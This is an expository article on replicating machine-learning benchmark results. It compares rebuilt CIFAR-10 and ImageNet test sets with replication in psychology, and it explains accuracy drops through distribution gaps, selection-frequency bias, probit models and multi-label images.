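A measured effect can shrink when a study is repeated, even if both studies are carried out faithfully and without mistakes. Suppose 100 teams each study the same weak effect, a true correlation of 0.15, with 100 participants per team. Their estimates will scatter around 0.15 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. An estimate must reach about 0.20 to be significant, and roughly 32 of the teams will get there. Those 32 estimates average about 0.26, while the other 68 average about 0.10. If journals publish only significant results, which is called publication bias, readers will see 32 studies that seem to agree on an effect nearly twice its real size.

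Suppose other researchers repeat the 32 published studies with 400 new participants each. Their estimates will average 0.15, because the luck that raised the first estimates doesn't carry over to new people. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone selects results for being high and then measures again. If the new teams assume the effect is 0.26, they will expect practically all 32 replications to be significant, but with a true effect of 0.15 only about 27 will be.

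Journals do seem to filter results in this way. When Tyner and colleagues collected 3,066 results from 200 papers without regard to significance, 89.6% were significant. The replications in SCORE and in the 2015 project had no such filter, because the teams reported every result. But if the original effects were all real and of this size, about 85% of replications would succeed even with publication bias, far more than SCORE's 49.3%. Many of the original effects must therefore have been absent or weaker than in the example, or the replications must have differed from the originals in ways that affected the results.

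For classifiers, the same process contributes to the adaptivity gap. The researcher in the previous section who published the best of twenty equally good networks was selecting for luck. But luck affects scores less on a large test set. If 1,000 networks all had a population accuracy of 93% and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would score about 93.8% on 10,000 images, so picking the best network once can't explain an eight-point drop. Repeatedly tuning on the same test set could in principle cause a larger drop.

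### Test images in the place of participants

In the comparison between a new test set and a repeated psychology study, the test images correspond to the participants, the trained classifier to the treatment, the labelling instructions to the protocol, and the published weights to preregistration. Some of these matches are closer than others.

In machine learning, new images play the role of new participants. They are convenient because a trained network normally gives the same image the same label every time, whereas a person may answer differently on a tired day. But a participant's response is already the measurement, while somebody has to decide on the correct label for a new image before it can be used to test the network. If the people labelling the new images are less careful, accuracy will fall even though the images are no harder.

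A classifier corresponds to the treatment in an experiment, but it can be reproduced more exactly than the treatment in most real experiments because a network's weights can be copied. Errington and colleagues report that cancer researchers had to ask the original authors for cell lines, antibodies and other materials for 136 of 193 experiments, and that the authors were willing to share them for 69% of those. Even psychologists with all the original materials can have trouble deciding what to use. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus, which a replication today could repeat with either Obama or the current president. In machine learning, once a rerun on the old test set has matched the original result, the network itself cannot be the cause of a change in accuracy on new data.

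Labelling instructions determine which answers count as correct. They also determine which images are included, since dataset builders usually discard photographs that the labellers can't agree on. In a medical trial, separate eligibility rules determine who is admitted, and a trial that admits sicker patients will report fewer recoveries even if the drug works just as well. Similarly, a team collecting new data that follows the written instructions but is a little more lenient about unclear photographs will report lower accuracy for the same model.

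Publishing a network's weights does only part of what preregistration does. It prevents anyone from adjusting the network to suit the new images, but the people collecting those images could still discard awkward photographs after seeing how the classifier did on them. SCORE's replication teams, by contrast, had to register their designs and analysis plans before starting. Publishing weights also doesn't undo any selection that came earlier. A psychologist who preregisters a study commits to one analysis before seeing the data, but a researcher normally releases a network's weights after choosing it from many candidates, often by looking at the test set.

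Replication in psychology differs most clearly from replication in machine learning in who or what is tested. Each psychology study normally recruits its own participants, so a lucky sample affects one paper, whereas thousands of classifiers have been tested on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Machine learning researchers can therefore use one new test set to recheck dozens of published results in an afternoon, which no psychologist can do. But thirty classifiers tested on one new set are not thirty independent replications, because any quirk in the new images affects all thirty. SCORE had a milder version of this problem when it tested several claims from one paper, so it gave each paper the same total weight regardless of how many claims came from it.

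Psychologists also often describe their populations loosely, so people could argue about whether Italians were suitable participants for a study of American racial attitudes. But both sides knew what recruiting more Americans would mean, whereas nobody can easily draw more images from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. Medical researchers who test a finished prediction model on patients from another hospital can at least say who the new patients are.

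### Which number is the effect?

An effect in psychology is usually a difference between two groups or a relationship between two measurements, so an effect of zero means there is no difference or relationship. A classifier's accuracy is more like the recovery rate among only the treated patients in a medical trial. That rate depends on both the treatment and how ill the patients were, and on its own it doesn't show whether the treatment is better than the alternative. The difference in accuracy between two classifiers on the same images is closer to an effect, with the older classifier as the control group.

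If the first section's two networks, which scored 93% and 96% on the old test set, both lose eight points on new images, the three-point difference between them has still replicated exactly. Researchers who introduce a new method usually claim that it beats older ones, so the difference is the result to check. Recht and colleagues found that the models stayed in largely the same order on their new test sets. Someone who plans to use the network to sort photographs needs the accuracy itself to hold, so for them an eight-point drop is a failed replication even if the order stays the same.

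Differences between the two networks are also easier to measure, because both are tested on the same images and an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. Suppose that, of 2,000 new images, 4% are classified correctly only by the better network and 1% only by the worse one. The standard error of the three-point difference is then about 0.5 points. It would be about 1.1 points if each network were tested on a separate set of 2,000 images and they scored about 85% and 88%.

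But publication bias is also most likely to distort differences between methods. A new method usually has to beat the old one to be worth a paper, and the margin is often small. If two equally good networks are tested on 10,000 images, and on 5% of them one network is right and the other wrong, chance alone will put the new one ahead by 0.3 points or more about one time in eleven. A researcher who tries a dozen variants can expect to find a lead of that size even if none of them is an improvement.

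## Image test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Recht and colleagues built two new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, by following the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet procedures as closely as they could. They then ran dozens of published classifiers on the old and new sets. Every classifier scored lower on the new images, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed.

### New images for CIFAR-10

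The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers entered about 75,000 nouns into search engines and filed each result under the noun they had searched for, so many pictures have little to do with their noun. CIFAR-10's creators chose nouns for each of their ten classes, paid students to pick out good pictures, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates. They left plenty of pictures unused, so Recht and colleagues could return to the same source.

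Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the keyword behind each one. The mix of keywords is unusual. For example, the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would not have matched the original. They therefore matched the proportions of the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

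Two of the authors then took the original roles of student labeller and supervising researcher. The labeller followed the original instruction sheet, looked at existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword before choosing new ones, and collected about 9,000 candidates. The researcher threw out pictures that were unclear or broke the instructions. They then drew a random sample from the rest with the right mix of keywords, and replaced any image that nearly duplicated another new image or one in the old dataset. The finished set has 2,021 images.

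The researchers kept the new test set small partly because they were running out of good pictures for some keywords. A larger set would have forced them to accept more doubtful pictures, which might have made the test harder. They also ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete, so they could not have chosen pictures, even unconsciously, by how well the classifiers did on them.

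### New images for ImageNet

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its organisers never released the labels for the test images, so most researchers use the validation images both to tune their networks and to report accuracy. Recht and colleagues therefore modelled their new test set on the validation set.

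Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of each class, at first only among photographs taken and uploaded in the year after July 2012, when the original dataset was complete. ImageNet's creators might already have taken the best photographs from the original period, though images from those years would have been a closer match in time. They sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" score, which might depend on a network trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that are easy for such networks to classify. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

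Like ImageNet's creators, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed, for example, an English foxhound. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

ImageNet's creators had kept pictures that enough workers agreed on, but they had not published the threshold for each class, and nobody could rehire the same workers years later. Recht and colleagues therefore mixed at least six old validation images into every grid of images shown to their workers, to measure how often the workers selected the old images. For each class, they then chose ten new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old ones.

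Finally, the team checked all 10,000 pictures and replaced mislabeled ones and near-duplicates over 33 rounds of revision. In one round, about half of the "great white sharks" turned out to be museum models or statues, far more than in the old set, so the team swapped some of them for live sharks. Such decisions are subjective, but they can't explain the drop in accuracy, because later tests of a network on the earlier versions showed that the revisions had raised its accuracy by about four points.

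### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. They used published code for all but a few older methods, which they programmed themselves.

| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
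| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27, 27 |
| Random features (weakest) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34, 34 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors (weakest) | 21.2% | 15.0% | 6.2 | 67, 67 |

Accuracy drops by 3 to 15 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. On ImageNet, the published range is 11 to 14 points, which applies to convolutional networks, then the standard type for images. The three classifiers based on Fisher vectors, an older technique, started at 35% accuracy or less and lost 6 to 11 points.

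The ImageNet figures in the table are top-1 accuracies, which count only the network's first choice. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of ImageNet's annual competition scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the fall was equivalent to about five years of progress.

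The ranking was much more stable. No classifier moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet by top-1 accuracy, and most of the moves were between classifiers with almost identical scores. PNASNet, for example, lost first place on ImageNet to a network that had been 0.4 points behind it, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

A straight line describes the relationship between old and new accuracy well:

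CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that a one-point lead on the old images becomes a larger lead on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best network led VGG by 5.4 points on the old test set and by 10.6 points on the new one.

These figures come from the 2019 paper. In the 2018 version, which covered only CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.62. The accuracy of the best classifier in that version fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and they reported in the abstract that deep networks lost 4 to 10 points. For the 2019 paper, they added five networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that learns how to alter training images so that a network sees more variety. One of these networks is now at the top of the table.

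The 2018 version also describes a real improvement that barely showed on the old test set. Cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training image, raised one network's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on the old images but by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

### Checks on the CIFAR-10 drop

An eight-point drop in accuracy on a carefully rebuilt test set could come from a mistake or an ordinary difference between the two sets. Recht and colleagues tested several such explanations on CIFAR-10, where retraining a network takes little compute.

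| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate confidence intervals | About ±1.2 points on the new set and ±0.6 or less on the old | Chance in the draw of images |
| Look for near-duplicates of training images in the old test set | About 800 of the 10,000 | Old images that networks had in effect already seen |
| Retune three training settings of a VGG network | New accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.8% at best | Settings that suit only the old images |
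| Retrain three networks and test them on other parts of CIFAR-10 | VGG scored 93.5% to 94.0% | An unusually easy or overused old test set |
| Add half the new images to the training data | 85.1% and 85.4% on the other half, up from 84.9% | A difference that a network can learn from 1,010 examples |
| Train networks to tell old images from new | 53.1% correct at best, where guessing gives 50% | An obvious difference in appearance |
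| Ask nine graduate students to label the hardest images in each set | On average 0.8 points better on the new ones | New images that people can't recognise |
| Rebuild the set with equal numbers in each class | The best network's drop stayed at 2.9 points | A shortage of ships, which made up 8% of the new images instead of 10% |

The near-duplicates inflated the old scores only slightly. They made up 8% of the test images, and classifiers got between 99% and 100% of them right. If a network with 93% accuracy overall got all of them right, its accuracy on the other 92% of the images was (93 − 8) / 0.92 = 92.4%. The near-duplicates therefore account for about 0.6 percentage points of the eight.

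The retraining check, a form of cross-validation, is the most direct test for the adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000. For each set, they trained a network on the other four plus the old test set, then tested it on the set left out. If years of tuning had fitted VGG's design and settings to the 10,000 images in the old test set, VGG should have done worse on a different 10,000. It did just as well, and so did the other two networks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the designers had also worked with the training images for years and might have adapted their networks to those too.

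Training on some of the new images provides much weaker evidence. The 1,010 added images made up only 2% of the training data, and with 1,011 images left for testing, the margin of error was about 2.2 points either way. A real gain of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A small difference between the two sets would be enough to explain the drop, even though a network trained to tell them apart barely beat guessing. Suppose that 8% of the new images are of a kind that never appears in the old set, and that VGG gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 93% to about 86%. On an equal mix of old and new images, a perfect detector could identify those images as new but would have to guess on the rest, so it would be right only 54% of the time. The network's measured accuracy of 53.1%, with a confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.6%, is consistent with this.

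Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop was a distribution gap, probably caused by small differences in how people had selected the images. They tested this on ImageNet, for which they had selection frequencies.

### Slopes above 1 and overfitting

Both fitted lines have slopes above 1, which is the main evidence against the idea that researchers had gradually overfitted the test sets. The lines would flatten if later gains had come only from tuning to the old images, and, all else being equal, their slopes would be about 0.5 if half of each gain had been real.

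It is reasonable to assume that later classifiers have been tuned more, since most build on earlier designs. CIFAR-10 has a steeper slope than ImageNet, although Recht and colleagues had also expected it to show more overfitting, because its small images let researchers try many settings with little compute.

Recht and colleagues point out that the slopes can't rule out a constant adaptivity gap. If tuning had raised every classifier's old score by the same five points, all of them would lose those five points on new images, and the line would move down without changing slope. Testing the classifiers on a hidden part of the original collection could reveal such a gap.

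### A model of image difficulty

On CIFAR-10, the best network lost 2.9 points on the new test set and the weakest lost 15.4. The slopes could also mean that better networks are less sensitive to the change of test set, but Recht and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model that produces the same pattern even though the change is identical for every classifier. They offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

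In the model, each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most x. This probability is Φ(0), or 50%, when skill equals difficulty, and Φ(1), or about 84%, when skill exceeds difficulty by 1.

Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all the images. To calculate it, let Z be a standard normal number independent of τ. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z ≤ s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ ≤ s. The sum Z + τ is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. So

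accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides removes the Φ. The result, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is called the probit of the accuracy. Write a₁ for a classifier's probit on the old test set and a₂ for its probit on the new one:

a₁ = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

a₂ = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

a₂ = u × a₁ + v

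with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The skill s has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line. And since u is positive, their order can't change.

For example, suppose image difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 in both test sets, and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2, or −0.354. The probit of every classifier's accuracy falls by 0.354, but the drop in accuracy itself depends on the classifier's accuracy on the original test set.

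| Old accuracy | Old probit | New probit | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.842 | −1.196 | 11.6% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.354 | 36.2% | 13.8 |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.488 | 68.7% | 11.3 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.291 | 90.2% | 4.8 |

The 95% classifier's accuracy drops less than half as much as the 80% classifier's because few of its correct answers were borderline. The gap between the two grows from 15 points to 21.5, a slope of 1.43. The model also explains why the Fisher-vector classifiers' accuracy drops only modestly, since they got so few images right to begin with. Across all the ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracies range from 21% to 83%, a straight line fits the probits of the accuracies better than the accuracies themselves.

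The 2018 version used a different model that divided the images into an easy group and a hard group, with more hard images in the new test set. It assumed that every classifier makes κ times as many errors on the hard group, so changing the test set would multiply every classifier's error rate by the same factor. But measured error rates roughly doubled for the weakest classifiers and tripled for some of the better ones, so the probit model describes the results better.

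Most of the apparent advantage of the better CIFAR-10 networks disappears on the probit scale, where the published accuracies fall by about 0.45 for the best network, 0.44 for VGG and 0.50 for the weakest classifier. The same increase in difficulty for every classifier would produce roughly the observed slope of 1.69, so the slope is not good evidence that better networks are more robust to a change of images.

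This also weakens the argument about overfitting, because the slope can be above 1 even when the adaptivity gap grows with accuracy. In the example above, suppose the 95% classifier gained three points from tuning on the old test images, so that its population accuracy was 92%. It would score 85.3% on the new images. The 80% classifier, if it gained nothing from tuning, would score 68.7%. The slope would be 1.11, even though the adaptivity gap grew from zero for the weaker classifier to three points for the stronger one.

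A stricter test of overfitting is whether the probit falls more for better classifiers. It doesn't on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the fall grows slightly, from about 0.32 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best network. If the best network's probit had fallen only as much as AlexNet's, its new accuracy would have been about 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Increasing overfitting might therefore explain only a point or two of that network's 10.7-point drop in accuracy. Even that may not be due to overfitting, because the probit would also fall more for better classifiers if the new images varied more in difficulty than the old ones.

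### How general is the straight line?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the pattern on far more models, over 3,000 in total. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 among 1,060 models, and 99.6% on ImageNetV2 among 219. Changing a network's size, training settings, training length or amount of training data only moved it along the line. The pattern also held for some larger changes in the test data, such as satellite photographs from later years.

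Simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. This is further evidence against overfitting, because researchers had spent years refining deep networks on CIFAR-10 and much less time on nearest neighbours. If that refinement had inflated the networks' old scores, the networks should have fallen below the line that the simple methods follow.

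Miller and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. These networks were less accurate on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, than on the original test set, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers reached similar conclusions with CIFAR-10.1. Because the ImageNet networks had not been fitted to CIFAR-10, their drop suggests that the new images are harder for current networks. The rest of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which makes networks better at images like those in the old set.

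To explain why a line might appear, Miller and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in many dimensions. The new distribution moves the centres of the clouds, partly in a random direction, and changes their spread. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary between the clouds, the old and new probits lie close to a straight line, and the deviations shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The proof requires that the classifiers don't depend on the random direction. If someone chose the new data to defeat particular classifiers, the probits could fall far from the line.

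The theory also suggests that the linear relationship should weaken if the new data have different correlations between pixels. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. A line explained only 44% of the variation when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations as real CIFAR-10 images.

The line can fail completely on data from a new source. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue slides used to test classifiers that detect breast cancer, and its new test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models that scored 95% on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the original score was no help in choosing between them.

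Later researchers found more exceptions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared accuracy on majority and minority groups within a dataset and found a curve instead of a line. The curve was more pronounced when the misleading correlation in the training data was stronger. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. They warn that researchers who choose models by accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones in such cases. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

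The rankings on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 stand despite these exceptions, since researchers have measured the relationship directly on those test sets. But the exceptions show that rankings may be less stable when the new data come from a different hospital or a different group of people.

### Would the same designs have won on a different dataset?

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 have the same classes and sources as the originals, and the networks had all learned from the original training images. The stable rankings might depend on these conditions. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the network designs that succeeded on ImageNet would also have outperformed other designs on a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible.

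ImageNot matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each, but differs in almost every other way. Its classes are 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". Its pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web, rather than from Flickr searches. No person checked the labels. A language model not trained on ImageNet compared each picture's caption with the dictionary definition of the noun, and the best matches went into the dataset. ImageNot and ImageNet differ so much that a network could learn to tell them apart with 97% accuracy, while the best attempt to tell CIFAR-10 from its replica reached 53.1%.

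Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine landmark designs from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet in 2012 to more recent ones such as EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt. Networks designed for ImageNet don't train well on ImageNot without some adjustment, and because the researchers knew the ImageNet ranking, they might have kept adjusting until they got it again. To prevent this, they fixed the number of training runs for each design in advance and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to train at all.

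The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt also divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's and found that these ratios were almost identical on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Still, a researcher in 2012 with only ImageNot would apparently have judged the same designs to be improvements.

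This replication tests whether a design's advantage holds. If the designs had succeeded only because they suited ImageNet's particular images, their lead over AlexNet should have shrunk or disappeared. Unlike the replications on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, it used retrained networks, so it doesn't test whether a published network's accuracy holds on new images and can't divide an accuracy drop into adaptivity and distribution gaps.

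How closely the gains on the two datasets agree depends partly on the measure. Going from AlexNet to the best design multiplied accuracy by about 1.5 on both datasets. But it cut the error rate by about two thirds on ImageNet, from 43% to 15%, and by only one third on ImageNot, from 60% to 40%. The order of the designs is the same under either measure, so it is the stronger result.

Even the order is less certain for designs with similar scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10 three times each, the error bars overlapped for most of the best ones. They also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which rankings carried over less consistently to some smaller and older datasets. The nine designs were chosen because each was a major advance, so their results on ImageNot are little help in judging a new method that beats the previous best by a few tenths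 of a point.

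## Why accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test set

On average, the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested scored 11.8 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the old ones. With 10,000 new images, chance can account for only about one of those points. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the new images were harder than the team realised, and whether the scoring treated some correct answers as mistakes.

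### Three test sets from one pool

The new test set was one of three that Recht and colleagues drew from the same pool of Flickr photographs. For each set, they made different use of a photograph's selection frequency, the share of annotators who had picked it.

| Test set | Ten images per class, chosen to... | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
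|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | have the same spread of selection frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | have a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | have the highest selection frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Accuracy on MatchedFrequency, the set most people now call ImageNetV2, is about 14 points lower than on TopImages, although both contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source. This gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks built to match it. Recht and colleagues concluded that even the best classifiers are "highly sensitive to minutiae of the data cleaning process" and called this behaviour brittle.

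Selection frequency clearly affects accuracy, but the measured differences in it don't explain the drop. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below MatchedFrequency's 0.73, so accuracy on MatchedFrequency should have been about the same or a little higher. The drop on Threshold0.7 is even harder to explain, because its images had much higher measured selection frequencies than the old ones and classifiers still did worse on them. Either the old images were easier in some way that selection frequency doesn't capture, or the new images' measured frequencies were too high.

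### How matching can pick harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the measured frequencies were too high. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone looks for coins in pile B that match those in pile A by flipping each pile B coin ten times and keeping the ones that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do so. These coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would give about five heads each. The original flips can't reveal the mistake because they were used to choose the coins.

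If seven or eight of ten annotators select a photograph, its true selection frequency (the share of all possible annotators who would select it) might be 0.6 or 0.9, and which is more likely depends on where the photograph came from. The pool of search results contains many poor pictures, so a high vote share there is often luck. ImageNet's creators had already filtered the old images for quality, so the same vote share is more likely to be an underestimate. A team that matches old and new images by vote share will therefore tend to choose new images that are less clear. This is regression to the mean, which also makes effects smaller when psychologists repeat a published study.

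Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the bias in a simplified model. Suppose the true selection frequencies s of the candidates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β. The old images follow one with parameters α + 1 and β, which puts more weight on high frequencies. Dividing the second curve by the first gives

s × (α + β) / α

A team that knew every s could therefore reproduce the old distribution by accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to s. In practice, the team knows only that k out of n annotators selected the image. It has to compare how common that result is among old images and among candidates, and the ratio is

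(α + β) / α × (α + k) / (n + α + β)

For an image with true frequency s, the average value of k is ns. Putting this in place of k and multiplying out gives the average acceptance rate, up to a constant:

n / (n + α + β) × s(α + β) / α + (α + β) / (n + α + β)

The term with s gives exactly the selection that a team with perfect knowledge would make. The other term doesn't depend on s, so it adds clear and unclear candidates at the same rate. A share n / (n + α + β) of the new test set therefore follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool.

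With α = β = 2, the true selection frequency averages 50% among the candidates and 60% among the old images. With ten annotators per image, the new test set is a mixture of 71% the intended distribution and 29% the unfiltered candidate pool, and its true average is about 57%. The measured frequencies that the team used for matching would still average 60%, so the set would look perfectly matched. Using forty annotators raises the intended share to 91%, but no finite number raises it to 100%.

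### Measuring the images again

The obvious test, as in the coin example, is to measure again. Engstrom and colleagues showed the old and new images to new Mechanical Turk workers, with 40 judging each image. They mixed the old and new images in the same grids so the workers couldn't tell which was which. The workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones, so the new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

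Both figures rose partly because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. These changes could also have caused the reversal, but the bias was already present in the original workers' votes. When the researchers repeated the matching with five of those votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as the theory predicts for noisier measurements. They also matched images using five votes and compared those votes with the ones they had not used. The five votes overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by two to three points.

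Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been if the matching had worked. Suppose a network gets 85% of clear images right and 50% of unclear ones, and that 20% of the old images but 40% of the new ones are unclear. Its accuracy on the new set is 71%. Reweighting the new images so that unclear ones carry only 20% of the weight raises this to 78%, so seven points of the drop came from the mix of images. They applied the same reweighting to the full range of selection frequencies.

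| Correction | Average drop left (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweight by the new measurements from 40 workers | 5.7 |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Instead, fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 |

The drop shrinks at each step because the reweighting relies on noisy measurements. Forty votes leave less bias than ten, but still leave some. The jackknife measures how much the result changes when one worker's votes are left out, and uses this to estimate the result with an unlimited number of workers. The statistical model treats the votes as noisy readings of a hidden true frequency and estimates accuracy at each true frequency. Its estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points either way and depends on the curves the researchers chose to fit, although changing the number of parameters made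 little difference.

About eight of the 11.7 points therefore come from a distribution gap that Recht and colleagues introduced by accident. The remaining 3.6 points combine the adaptivity gap with any remaining distribution gap, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. They suspected that some of the remainder came from further bias in how people had chosen the images. For example, both ImageNet's original annotators and those Recht and colleagues hired later had accepted the old photographs, but only the later group had accepted the new ones. If the reweighted new images are at least as hard as the old ones, adaptivity accounts for at most 3.6 points.

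The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting based on the slope of the fitted line. For this group of networks, the slope was 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 afterwards, with a margin of 0.09. Gains on the old images still carry over almost one for one to the new images, which rules out severe overfitting, but the data no longer rule out slight overfitting in later networks.

### Photographs with several right answers

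Top-1 accuracy counts only one label per image as correct, but many ImageNet photographs contain several of the 1,000 classes. A picture labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a coffee mug. One picture labelled "picket fence" shows people in wedding clothes in front of the fence, and a network that answers "gown" is marked wrong. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that annotators accepted a network's prediction almost as often as they accepted ImageNet's own label.

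Photographs that show several objects but have only one label could explain part of the drop if the new set has more of them, or if networks are more likely to name an object other than the labeled one in the new set. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this by reviewing 40,683 images from the old and new sets. Three of the researchers looked at every distinct answer that 72 networks had given, 182,597 in all, and marked each as right or wrong. Of the old images, 18.2% had more than one correct label. Counting any correct label raised the networks' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, but accuracy was still five to eight points lower on the new images than on the old ones.

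Shankar and colleagues then took the test themselves. Five of them practised on other ImageNet images and wrote a labelling guide with notes on hundreds of easily confused classes. Over four weeks, each labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, taking a median of 26 seconds per image. In the table, any valid label counts as correct.

| Participant | Old images | New images | Drop (points) |
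|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Human A did worse than AdvProp and FixRes on the old images but better than both on the new ones, so higher accuracy alone can't explain why people's scores stayed stable. The contrast between people and networks is even sharper for the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where people didn't have to tell dog breeds apart. The best person got more than 99% right on both sets, while the best network fell from 95% to 89%.

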